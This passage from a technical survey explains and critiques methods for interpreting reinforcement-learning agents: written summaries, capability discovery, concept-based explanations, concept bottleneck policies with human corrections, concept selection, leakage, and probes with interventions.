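Other methods show the order of events, which a formula for a single action leaves out. An abstract policy graph groups similar states into nodes and labels each node with the agent's action. Its arrows show how likely the agent is to move from one node to another. The CAPS method also describes each node in a sentence. Another approach lists landmarks, the milestones an agent tries to reach, and shows which must come first.

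*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find patterns in an agent's behavior. A handwritten program describes each observation and action in words, and GPT-4 Turbo summarizes the descriptions from 50 episodes. In one summary, for an agent that unlocks a door in a small grid, the model estimated the average episode length at 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25.

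The same summary describes the agent as turning toward the nearest key or door, "suggesting a straightforward heuristic of minimizing distance to the target". A user can check a recording to see whether the agent turns this way, but the heuristic is a guess about how the policy works that the 50 episodes cannot confirm. Language models can also invent patterns, so Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with those of six experts and found substantial agreement. In a user study, people preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-style videos and were at least as good at identifying agents from them.

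### What can the agent do?

Users can't tell from a summary of an agent's past behavior which new tasks they can give it. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022) compile a list of an agent's capabilities without looking at its code. A capability is a change the agent can bring about, however many keystrokes it takes. Their method requires the agent, a simulator, and a definition of each of the user's predicates.

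Their main example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and escape through a door. The program works as follows:

1. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and records the states the agent passes through.
2. It translates these states into predicates and removes repetitions. Every remaining change from one description to the next is a candidate capability.
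3. It replaces the names of objects with variables and merges candidates that now match.
4. For each candidate and predicate, it considers whether the predicate must be true, must be false or does not matter. It then looks for a test that would come out differently under two of these options.
5. It turns the test into a series of game states and asks the agent to get from each one to the next. The result rules out options that do not fit.

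To find out whether Ganon must be alive or dead at the start, for example, the program puts Link next to a living Ganon and asks the agent to reach the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, so "must be dead" is wrong. The finished description is:

```
capability c4 (player, monster, cell1, cell2)
  before:  player at cell1, monster at cell2,
           monster alive, monster next to player
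  after:   cell2 clear, monster not alive,
           monster not at cell2, monster not next to player
```

A person would call this "defeat Ganon". The tests use states rather than commands because the agent cannot interpret the user's words, and because the same capability can require different keystrokes in different places.

A capability's precondition can therefore differ from an action's. In Sokoban-switch, a push fails when the switch is off, but an agent that knows the rules can still move the box by walking to the switch, then coming back and pushing. "The switch is on" is therefore a precondition of the push, but not necessarily of the capability to move the box.

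Verma and colleagues prove that the descriptions fit all the recorded behavior, and that with unlimited random recordings the program eventually finds every capability the vocabulary can express. They assume that an action always has the same outcome in a given state and that the agent sees the full state. They also assume *local connectivity*, which means that the agent can get between any two states that share a description in the user's terms. Local connectivity fails in Sokoban if the vocabulary cannot express that a box is stuck in a corner. The program could then list "move the box to the target" as possible from a state where the box can never move.

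The researchers tested the program on four simple grid games. Some agents searched for a path with a standard algorithm (A*), and others followed handwritten policies, so none had learned to play. Larger grids required more tests. The agents with handwritten policies usually needed more tests than the searching agents, because many of the requested states were not on the paths they followed, but they answered each test faster.

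The researchers recruited 108 people for the user study and analyzed 84 responses, although they report discarding 23, which would leave 85. One group read descriptions of the agent's keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. For each of five pairs of pictures, both groups chose the sequence that would lead from the first picture to the second. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and gave more correct answers, but the researchers report significance tests only for the times.

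This result supports describing an agent at a higher level than keystrokes. It is weaker evidence for the learned descriptions, because no group read capability descriptions written by a person. The answer options also differed between the groups, and a plan made of capabilities is probably easier to check than a list of keystrokes.

Verma and colleagues leave partially observable settings to future work, but later research has relaxed other assumptions. In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) learn capabilities whose results are uncertain. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to systems such as foundation models, large general-purpose models that people increasingly use for planning. Their program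 chooses test tasks using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising options more deeply than others.

### Why this move?

State2Explanation, the method of Das and colleagues that improved people's play in Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, gives a reason for a single move. They set three conditions for a concept in a sequential task:

- **It belongs to human knowledge of the task.** "Higher Q-value" does not qualify, but "capturing a queen" does.
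- **It relates to the goal.** One example from chess is "king safety".
- **It applies to many situations.** "Checkmate" does, while a list of every piece on the board does not.

A concept can also describe several steps, such as "rotate wrist" for a robot. The definition leaves out moves whose only purpose is to prepare another move, such as advancing a pawn to capture a rook two moves later, so these moves have no concept. This is a serious gap because users probably need the most help with such moves.

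The system learns a *joint embedding*, which places game situations and sentences in the same space of numbers. One network turns the current and previous states into a point s, and another turns a sentence into a point e. The pair of states shows which action the agent took. Training minimizes

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (‖sᵢ − eᵢ‖ − yᵢ)²

where y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it does not. Matching pairs therefore end up close together, and other pairs about one unit apart. To explain a new move, the system finds the nearest sentence in a fixed list. If "blocks the opponent from a win" is at a distance of 0.1 and "provides center dominance" at 0.8, the user reads: "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win". The list includes a sentence for generic moves, so the system can also report that a move follows no particular strategy.

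In Lunar Lander, the nearest sentence was almost always the right one. In Connect 4, average recall was 88%, and most mistakes involved blocked wins and blocked rows of three. Training used about 3 million examples for Connect 4 and 2 million for Lunar Lander, all labeled by rules the researchers wrote. In these two games, the rules could have produced the explanations without a network. The network would be more useful where only people can label the concepts, but people could not feasibly label millions of examples.

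The same system can help train an agent. The agent gets an extra reward when the system retrieves a sentence that names a concept, a form of *reward shaping*. In Connect 4, the agent reached a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than one rewarded only for the result. About 14% of the retrieved explanations were wrong, but the agent did not learn significantly more slowly than with error-free labels. In Lunar Lander, the agent did about as well as one trained with the game's own detailed reward. Das and colleagues had taken their concepts from that reward, so this result mainly shows that the network could reproduce that reward.

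The concepts also affect how to read the user studies. People improved about as much with retrieved explanations as with error-free ones. Their score was the average reward per move, calculated with the reward functions used to train the agents. In Connect 4, those functions give points for individual concepts, so a player who learned from the explanations to take the center column could score higher without winning more games.

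Even a correct sentence may not give the agent's reason for a move. The embedding takes game states as input, but nothing from inside the agent, so two agents that make the same move in the same position get the same explanation.

### Naming parts of a picture

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Learning to Explain*, 2025) trained agents that attach concepts to regions of the screen. The agent's network divides each Atari frame into small squares, filters out those it treats as irrelevant, and links the rest to concepts such as "ball" or "opponent". In Pong, the output is the game screen with the squares around the ball in one color and those around the player's paddle in another. A second network, trained beforehand on frames that people had labeled, supplies the correct colors during training.

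The agents scored higher than ordinary ones in five of six games. In BattleZone, for example, they averaged 28,200 points, compared with 17,000, though over only five test episodes. In a study with 30 people and three of the games, an average of about 82% agreed that the agent had labeled a given concept correctly. The figure ranged from 55% for the command ship in Space Invaders to 93% for the ball in Pong. In each game, more than 70% preferred these explanations to three alternatives. But participants were asked to judge how well each method related regions to predefined concepts, and none of the alternatives used such concepts.

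Unlike the methods above, this one builds the concepts into the policy. The probability of each action is

P(action | x) = softmax( Σ_c γ_c(x) · β_c )

Here x is the picture, γ_c is the average attention from its squares to concept c, and β_c is a fixed set of scores for the actions. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Ji and colleagues argue that γ_c faithfully shows how much concept c contributes.

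But averaging over the squares removes their positions from the formula, and playing Pong requires knowing where the ball is. The network presumably encodes the ball's position in small differences in the amount of attention, which a user looking at colored squares would not notice. The colors also come from what people expect an agent to look at, so their agreement with human opinion is partly built in. Ji and colleagues list explanations of long-term behavior as future work.

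### Explaining a whole trajectory

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, explain complete trajectories without using concepts. They start from the importance I(s) above and multiply it by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal:

I(s, a) = I(s) · |V(s) / V(s_final)|

V(s) is the reward the agent expects from state s onward, and s_final is the goal state. If V(s_final) is 20 and the best and worst actions differ by 8, a state with a value of 10 has an importance of 4, and a state with a value of 18 has an importance of 7.2. The importance of the trajectory is the average over all its steps.

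The system ranks the trajectories, takes the best result among the top few, and replays it repeatedly, each time forcing the agent to take a different action at one step and then letting it continue normally. The output is a chart of how long each version took. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the chart shows the user that every tested deviation made the agent take longer than it did originally.

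The researchers collected trajectories throughout training, so they had both good and bad ones. In Lunar Lander, the five top-ranked trajectories earned an average reward of 207, compared with 117 when ranked by I(s) alone. But sorting the trajectories by reward would have found the highest rewards directly, so this result does not show that the new measure identifies better explanations. Clifford and colleagues also note that the ranking offers less insight for a fully trained agent, because most of its trajectories are almost equally good.

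The chart does not show what was wrong with the other paths. Concept classifiers could add this by describing the steps where a change worsened the outcome the most.

### Comparing the forms of explanation

| Form | What it needs | What it leaves out | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for an action | Concept classifiers and a record of choices | The agent's reasons and the order of events | It covers states the agent never visited |
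| Written summary | Episodes described in words and a language model | Rare behavior | The model invents a pattern or a motive |
| Capability list | Predicates, a simulator and an agent that accepts goals | Costs, and what the agent will choose to do | States with the same description allow different things |
| Retrieved sentence | Many labeled moves and a fixed list of sentences | Moves that only prepare later ones | The sentence does not fit, or fits but was not the reason |
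| Labeled picture | Labeled frames and a specially built policy | Facts that have no place on the screen | The attention encodes more than the named concept |
| Ranked trajectories | Value estimates and a simulator | The facts that made a path better | The value estimates are inaccurate |

Only the formula and the written summary could use concepts about the past without changes to the method. For the formula, a classifier that takes the trajectory as input adds another column to the table. If a hospital robot disinfects its gripper between wards, the answer to "When do you go to the sink?" could be "when the gripper has not been disinfected since the last ward". The same approach works for observation histories. For the written summary, the descriptions given to the language model can include such concepts.

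As in the search for preconditions, a fact about the past may fit the agent's behavior by coincidence. A robot that always visits the kitchen before the hall will appear to turn left in the hall because it has been to the kitchen, even if it would have turned left without going there.

Capability discovery would need a larger change, because its tests place the agent in a chosen state, and no arrangement of objects in the simulator makes "has already visited this ward" true. The program would have to replay a suitable history first or add a memory proposition to the simulator's state. State2Explanation allows concepts that span several steps, but its network receives only two states, so it would need a recurrent network for concepts that depend on earlier ones. The labeled pictures have no square for "has touched the key". The trajectory ranking has no concepts to replace, but it keeps the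 whole path, so a classifier for past events could describe the result.

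## Policies that choose actions through concepts

Most of the methods described so far apply concept classifiers to an agent that would act the same without them. In a concept bottleneck policy, π(s) = f(g(s)), g predicts concepts from the state s, and f selects the action using only those predictions. If g predicts that a door is locked, f receives no other information about the door.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trains g and f together by minimizing

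L = L_RL + λ · L_C

L_RL is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO. L_C is the sum of the errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets their weight. Training therefore needs correct concept values. Grupen took these from the games themselves, and LICORICE reduces how many a developer needs.

With λ at 0.5 or below, the agents earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO agents. Reward fell when λ was above 0.75, and with λ at 5 or more, reward dropped to zero in all but the simplest game because the concept errors dominated the training updates. A developer can also train g first and then train f on g's predictions. In Grupen's cooking game, this worked about as well as training them together.

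### Bottlenecks in games and robots

In the cooking game, two agents make tomato soup. After training, Grupen replaced each agent's predictions about its teammate with fixed values. Reward collapsed in a team where one agent fetched tomatoes and the other carried dishes, but it did not change in a team whose members cooked separately. When Grupen replaced one concept at a time, only the direction the teammate was facing mattered. Agents trained without that concept relied instead on whether the teammate was holding soup. The concepts developers choose for a bottleneck agent therefore partly determine what it relies on.

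Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to defend a goal in a game of tag. The concepts included each opponent's relative position and orientation, the attackers' strategy, and which opponent to pursue. One version of the policy used only concepts. Another had fewer concepts, without position and orientation, but also a *residual*, a set of unnamed numbers that passes other information to f. The defenders' win rates in simulation were:

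| Team size | Concepts only | Fewer concepts plus residual | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 83% | 51% | 19% |
| 3 against 3 | 74% | 55% | 16% |
| 5 against 5 | 78% | 32% | 31% |

The strict bottleneck did best, but the researchers had designed its concepts to contain everything the policy needed. The concept labels also gave it training information that the policy without concepts lacked. When the researchers removed position and orientation from the concepts without adding a residual, the win rate in the smallest game fell from 83% to 23%.

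Both systems use a neural network for f, so a user can see the concepts but not how the policy combines them. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) makes this step readable too. Its agents start from a list of objects with properties such as position and color, compute relations such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree. The researchers first train a small neural network and then convert it into the tree.

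These agents scored about as well as ordinary deep learning agents, or better, in nine Atari games. The comparison favored them somewhat, because the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and added rewards in some games. The object lists also came from the game's memory. In a test with a neural network for f, missed objects and noisy positions made a noticeable difference only in Kangaroo.

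In Pong, the tree showed that an agent was choosing its moves mainly from the height of the opponent's paddle. The game makes that paddle follow the ball, so the two heights were more than 99% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, this agent and the ordinary deep agents played about as badly as random ones. Saliency maps had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent retrained without the opponent in its list of objects could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

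*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck to choose a robot's next skill, such as opening a microwave. A language model proposes concepts, people review them, and a vision-language model labels training images with them. A network then learns to give each concept a value between 0 and 1, and a decision tree compares these values with thresholds to choose the skill. The robot does not need the vision-language model after training.

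Each method's score was the share of a task's skill sequence it got right before its first mistake. On heating bread, the tree scored 85%, compared with 80% for a linear rule using the same concepts and 68% for a vision-language model choosing skills directly. On making coffee, the scores were 37%, 18% and 5%, in the same order. On the easiest task, putting away fruit and snacks, the linear rule scored 100% and the tree 95%. All these methods also had information from the previous step.

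### Correcting a concept while the agent runs

If g makes a mistake, a person can overwrite the concept's value and run f again. Wen and colleagues show how this works in a moment from the bread task, when the bread is already in the microwave and the robot should close the door:

```
predicted   bread-inside-microwave = 0.555   below 0.578   open the microwave
corrected   bread-inside-microwave = 1.0     above 0.578   close the microwave
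```

The threshold of 0.578 comes from training the tree to choose skills, so it may not match the point at which a person would call the concept true. A screen that displayed every value above 0.5 as "true" would have shown the user the correct fact while the tree acted as if the concept were false. The display should use the tree's threshold or show both numbers.

Correcting a concept's value changes the action but not the predictor g. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), Yan, Feng and colleagues point out that overwriting a value does not change the visual evidence the predictor uses. The predictor may make the same mistake on the next similar picture, and somebody then has to correct the value again or retrain g.

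Zabounidis and colleagues tested corrections on four small wheeled robots with policies trained only in simulation. The concepts-only team won 5 of 20 games without corrections and 19 of 20 when a program supplied the correct value of every concept at every step. This is strong evidence that most of the failures came from g, since f played well once it had accurate concepts. But a person could hardly provide every opponent's position and orientation that often.

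The policy with the residual won 2 of 20 games without corrections and none with them. However, its concepts did not include position and orientation, so the program could not correct the facts that mattered most. The comparison therefore does not show whether the residual itself was the problem.

Correcting only some concepts may also have unexpected effects. The robots won 80% of games when the program corrected only position and orientation, and 60% when it corrected everything except the attackers' strategy. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but Zabounidis and colleagues report that correcting the other concepts made the predictions of strategy worse.

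### Choosing which concepts the policy needs

A policy that uses many concepts is harder to understand, but leaving out a concept it needs can make its decisions much worse. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), a method for choosing k concepts from a larger list. DRS looks for concepts that separate states in which the same action has different consequences.

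It starts with a policy trained without concepts and estimates its Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Rewards t steps ahead count γᵗ as much as immediate ones, where γ is a number below 1. The *Q-distance* between two states is the largest difference for any action:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The *abstraction error* of a concept set is the largest Q-distance between two states that the set cannot tell apart:

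ε(g) = max { D(s, s′) : g(s) = g(s′) }

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a ring. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 for each step that it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing in states 2 and 4. With γ = 0.9, which reproduces their results, the best possible Q-values are:

| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

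If the only concept is "the state's number is even", states 1 and 3 look the same, and so do 2 and 4. The Q-values match within each pair, so ε = 0. The policy can stay in odd states and move in even ones, which gives the best possible average return, 9.5.

If the only concept is "the number is divisible by 3", the policy can recognize state 3 but has to choose the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Staying is best in state 1 but would trap the agent in states 2 and 4. The best compromise is to keep moving in one direction until the agent reaches state 3, for an average return of about 9.1. Here ε is 1.9, the difference between staying in state 1 and staying in state 2.

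#### The optimization

DRS sets x_j to 1 if it selects concept j, and Y(s, s′) to 1 if it counts two states as separated. It then solves:

```
minimize    Σ D(s,s′) · (1 − Y(s,s′))

subject to  Σ x_j ≤ k
            Y(s,s′) ≤ Σ_j x_j · [c_j(s) ≠ c_j(s′)]
            Y(s,s′) ≤ Y(t,t′)   if D(s,s′) < D(t,t′)
            Y = 1 for at least a share ρ of the pairs
              with different best actions
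```

The objective adds up the Q-distances of the pairs of states that the selected concepts do not separate. The first constraint limits the number of concepts, and the second counts two states as separated only if a selected concept differs between them. The third gives priority to pairs with larger Q-distances, which makes the policy easier to learn.

Raman and colleagues prove that the solution has the smallest possible abstraction error when ρ is 0. But in their experiments they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the priority constraint because this worked better. The proof does not apply to that version, which can leave a very different pair together in order to separate several less different ones. Suppose one concept would separate a pair at distance 2, and another would separate three pairs at distance 1. The sum favors the second concept and leaves ε at 2, although the first would have reduced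 it to 1.

#### What the performance bound guarantees

Raman and colleagues use an earlier theorem to limit how much return a policy can lose by using only the selected concepts:

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V* is the best possible return from state s, and V_c is the return of the best policy based on the concepts. If ε is 0, the bound proves that the concepts lose nothing. For larger errors it soon becomes uninformative. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1,

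```
bound on the loss         2 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9)²  =  20
largest possible return   1 / (1 − 0.9)         =  10    (rewards from 0 to 1)
```

No policy can lose 20 when the most it could earn is 10, and the bound drops below 10 only when ε is less than 0.05. In the ring, the divisible-by-3 concept gives a bound of 380, while the actual loss is at most 0.9. The bound is a reason to look for a small ε, but a developer still has to measure the policy's performance.

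#### Results with perfect and imperfect predictors

The researchers compared DRS with choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose values varied most, and a greedy method based on Q-values. Each method could select a quarter of the available concepts. When the policy received the correct concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in an insulin-dosing simulation, 28% in the grid game MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. DRS did poorly in Pong. These percentages are relative, so they can look large when the best alternative scored low.

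For predictors that make mistakes, the researchers developed a second version, DRS-log. If a concept differs between two states and its predictor is right with probability δ, the two predictions still differ when both are right or both are wrong:

P(still separated) = δ² + (1 − δ)²

This is 90.5% when accuracy is 95% and 74.5% when it is 85%. DRS-log therefore tends to select concepts that are easy to predict, or several concepts that separate the same states. With imperfect predictors, both versions beat the alternatives by at least 58% in CartPole and were best or nearly best in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing.

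In another test, a simulated user corrected a random half of the selected concepts. DRS then led by 87% in MiniGrid and 40% in CartPole, but only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. Good selection makes corrections more useful because more of them concern facts that affect the action. It may also remove a concept a user wants to ask about, if that concept doesn't affect the reward.

DRS did poorly in Pong with correct values but, oddly, did well with imperfect predictors. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts allowed better use of uncertainty. But the imperfect predictors gave the policy unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so a score for "the ball is above the middle" could also indicate roughly how far above it is.

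### When concept values carry extra information

*Leakage* occurs when predicted concept values give f information that the concepts themselves do not contain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the predicted value, and Y is the correct output, which for a policy is the best action. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a robot's score for "door locked" is 0.91 when the key is on the table and 0.97 when the key is in a drawer. A user would read both as "locked", but f could use the difference to determine where the robot goes.

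Most of the recent evidence comes from image classification. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and still got more than 85% accuracy on a set of 100 image classes. In the models they examined, both g and f were linear. Two linear steps amount to one, so the classifier could work as if the concepts were not there. They added a nonlinear layer to g, which prevents the two steps from reducing to one, but f could still use small differences in the scores.

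*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage. The developer retrains the model after giving each training example the concept labels of another, randomly chosen example. These labels reveal nothing about the correct output, so a model that stays accurate must be getting its information some other way. In the paper's tests, there was strong leakage in a popular kind of model that learns concepts without human labels, because its classifier used the continuous scores.

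A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Grupen replaced all of a policy's predicted concepts with their true values in a game about cleaning a river and harvesting fruit. Reward fell slightly, which suggests a small amount of leakage. However, the replacement also corrected ordinary prediction errors, which should have raised the reward, so the loss from removing leaked information may have been larger than the observed drop.

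The most direct remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it. This removes the information in the decimals, but it also means f can't take into account whether a prediction is uncertain. Training g first and then freezing it prevents training on the reward from adding extra information to the scores, but it does not remove information that is already there. Some of the linear models that worked with random strings were trained in this order. A decision tree limits leakage if it uses one threshold per concept, but with several it can distinguish many values of the same score.

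A model can also detect a concept correctly while relying on the wrong part of an image. Yan and colleagues show a model that correctly detected the inside of a lampshade but relied mostly on the lamp's stem. In a game, a classifier might detect a skull from the platform where skulls usually appear, and then fail when the skull moves. To address this problem, Yan and colleagues train on images in which people have marked each concept's location. On six datasets, their method scored 9 to 42 percentage points higher than the best competing method on a measure of whether the model relies on the right part of the image.

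### When the right action depends on the past

A policy with a bottleneck over single states must choose the same action whenever the current concepts are the same. This fails if the right action depends on something that happened earlier. Suppose a robot sees a closed microwave with bread inside. If it has not heated the bread yet, it should start the microwave, and if it has, it should open the door. If the microwave looks the same before and after heating, g gives the same values both times, and no f can choose the right action in both cases.

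Wen and colleagues add the concept values from the previous step, so the tree receives [c_{t−1}, c_t]. This raised the completion rate from 36% to 85% for heating bread and from 23% to 37% for making coffee. It made no real difference for putting away fruit and snacks, where the current picture is usually enough. The trees stayed about the same size despite having twice as many inputs. A condition such as "the door was open one step ago" is still easy to read.

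The tree would need a longer window to use events further back. With 20 concepts, a ten-step window would give it 200 inputs, many of them nearly identical. A concept such as "has heated the bread" needs only one input and is easier to understand, but it requires either a classifier that reads the history or a memory proposition that records the event.

In the tag game, each defender's target is a concept of this kind. The target is at first the closest opponent, and it changes only after somebody tags that opponent, so the current positions are not always enough to identify it. Zabounidis and colleagues use recurrent layers, which can store the target.

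The policy is easier to understand if its memory is inside g, because f then still receives only named concepts. If f has its own memory, that memory works like a residual. It can hold any information that helps the policy choose actions, so the user may see the same concepts lead to different actions without being shown why. Showing the user f's earlier inputs would help, but the user would still have to work out which ones mattered.

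Corrections are also harder with memory. If a person changes "has heated the bread" to true for one step, a recurrent g may change it back at the next step because its hidden state still records the opposite. The system must correct the stored memory as well as the displayed value. This is straightforward for a memory proposition, but a hidden state may have no single number to change.

### Choosing between a bottleneck and a post-hoc explanation

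The main advantage of a bottleneck is that f receives information about the state only through the concept layer, so a user can correct a decision by correcting a mistaken concept value. Correcting a post-hoc classifier changes the explanation but not the agent's action.

The guarantee is only that information passes through the concepts, which must also have clear meanings to explain a decision. *Prism* (2026) trained a Go agent with a bottleneck that did not measurably reduce its performance. Replacing the moves for one concept, C16, with random ones cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 52%. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), forcing any of three learned concepts to 0 cut a team's win rate in a combat game from 100% to 10% or less. Both policies clearly depend on their concepts, but a user would still need to know what C16 means to understand the Go agent's moves.

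A post-hoc method leaves the agent free to use information outside the chosen concepts, which matters most when nobody knows which concepts are sufficient. The tag players, for example, did much worse without position and orientation. With this method, developers can also explain an agent they already have, add a concept without retraining the agent, and give different users different vocabularies. In a bottleneck, a classifier's mistake can make a robot open the microwave when it should close it.

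A bottleneck seems worth the restrictions for a robot with a limited set of skills and facts that people can check, but the post-hoc approach is usually more practical for an agent that already plays well in a complex game. The two can also be combined. Users cannot learn from a bottleneck alone what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but if a simulator is available, the search for a missing precondition can provide this information for a bottleneck agent too.

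In Pong, a post-hoc comparison of moves could correctly show the user that moving up was better because the ball was above the paddle, even though the agent chose that move by tracking its opponent.

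## Testing whether the agent itself uses a concept

To explain the Pong agent's move by the concept "the ball is above the paddle", a system has to show that the concept was true, that the agent's network *encodes* it, and that the agent *uses* it. The network encodes the concept if its activations differ between states where the concept is true and states where it is false. The agent uses the concept if a different encoded value would have led to a different move.

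| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ball is above the paddle | A concept classifier applied to the state |
| The network encodes this | A classifier applied to the activations, with controls |
| The move depends on it | A change to the encoded value that changes the move as expected |

A classifier over states supports only the first claim, however accurate it is, because none of its input comes from inside the agent. An agent can also use a concept that doesn't hold in the current state, as the delivery robot did when it took the long corridor because it wrongly believed a door was locked.

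### When it is enough for the concept to be true

A user who wants to predict or repair the agent needs to know how it reached its decision (a process account). For example, someone who thought the Pong agent followed the ball would have wrongly expected it to keep playing well with the opponent hidden. An explanation of why one decision is better than another (a preference account) is enough for a user who only wants to learn the game or check their own plan.

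Sreedharan and Kambhampati take this distinction from the AI researcher Pat Langley. They warn that users may form wrong beliefs about an agent's reasoning if a system presents a preference account as a process account. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, is stricter, accepting only genuine insight into why the agent acted and rejecting plausible rationalizations after the fact. He concludes that agents should make decisions transparently from the start, which rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets.

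Langley's standard seems too strict for questions about the task, where the rules of the game determine the answer, but right for questions about the agent. Suppose a car swerves because it misread a lane marking, and a jaywalker happened to be in the road. The jaywalker may justify the swerve, but citing the jaywalker as the reason would mislead an engineer about what the car will do next time.

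Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest two ways to get closer to a process account. One is to change the concept in the current state and see whether the agent chooses differently, much as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent in Pong. The other is to train concept classifiers on the network's intermediate activations.

### Reading a concept from activations

To read a concept from a network's activations, researchers train a small classifier, or probe. If z is the list of activations in one layer, a linear probe estimates the probability of the concept as

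p = σ(w · z + b)

Training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers usually keep probes simple so that a probe cannot compute the concept itself from other information.

The vector w points in the direction in which the probe becomes more confident. Kim and colleagues, who introduced this idea for image classifiers in 2018, call such a direction a *concept activation vector*. They also use it to estimate how much the concept matters to the output. For an agent that computes a value Q(z, a) for each action, the corresponding measure is

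S = ∇Q(z, a) · w / ‖w‖

S is positive if a small step toward the concept would raise the value of action a. A small step may not change which action has the highest value, so a positive S does not show that the decision depends on the concept.

In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. They probed different layers at different stages of training and found that the network had come to encode many of these concepts. But AlphaZero could encode a concept without using it to choose its moves.

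#### Controls for a probe

A probe can be accurate without detecting the concept it is meant to detect. In Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball, a probe for the ball's height could score well on ordinary play by reading activations that encode only the paddle's height. To rule this out, a developer would have to test the probe on frames where the two heights differ.

Sun and Kazakov (2026) ran unusually thorough controls in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*. Their agent, the language model Qwen3-32B, handled customer requests in a simulated shop by calling software tools. The concept was whether a later call uses the output of an earlier one, as when the agent looks up a customer's number and then uses it to find an order.

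They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Activations, with shuffled labels (average of 500 runs) | 0.491 |
| Order and number of the calls | 0.792 |
| Order and number of the calls, plus activations of an untrained network | 0.738 |
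| Order and number of the calls, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Activations, with a larger nonlinear probe | 0.866 |

The shuffled labels show that the probe did not succeed just by memorizing. The other controls suggest that little of the score may come from the activations, since the order and number of the calls alone account for about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing. Comparing 0.869 only with 0.5 would therefore make the result look much stronger than it is. Sun and Kazakov also tested each of their 105 trajectories with a probe trained only on the others, because steps from one conversation resemble each other.

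Shuffling labels only among examples at the same position also controls for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they must have used more than the position.

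#### Why an accurate probe does not show use

Suppose that two of the numbers in Joe's policy network work as follows:

```
z₁ = 1 if the skull is on the left, otherwise 0
z₂ = 1 if Joe is at his usual jumping spot, otherwise 0
Joe jumps if z₂ = 1
```

A probe that reads z₁ detects the skull perfectly and would pass every control above, but Joe would jump at the same spot even if the skull were gone. To find this out, researchers have to change z₁ and see whether he still jumps.

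### Changing the encoded value

In a bottleneck policy, a person can overwrite a concept's value directly. In an ordinary network, researchers first have to find where the value is stored. A common method is to add the probe's own vector to the activations, with a strength α:

z′ = z + αw

Adding αw to the activation z raises the probe's log odds by α‖w‖², since w · (z + αw) = w · z + α‖w‖². The same probe's output at that point in the network will therefore always change, whether or not the agent uses the concept, so evidence of use has to come from what the agent does next.

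A large enough disturbance to the network can change an action regardless of what the added vector represents, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of similar length. The new action should also make sense for the concept's new value. If adding "the skull is on the left" made Joe stand still forever, it would show only that the edit had disrupted the network.

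A failed edit is weak evidence that the agent does not use a concept. The network may store the fact in several places, or the probe may have found a direction that correlates with the concept but that later layers do not use.

### A Sokoban agent's plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combines probes and interventions to test whether an agent plans ahead. The agent plays ordinary Sokoban, with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers did not give it a separate model for predicting the results of actions.

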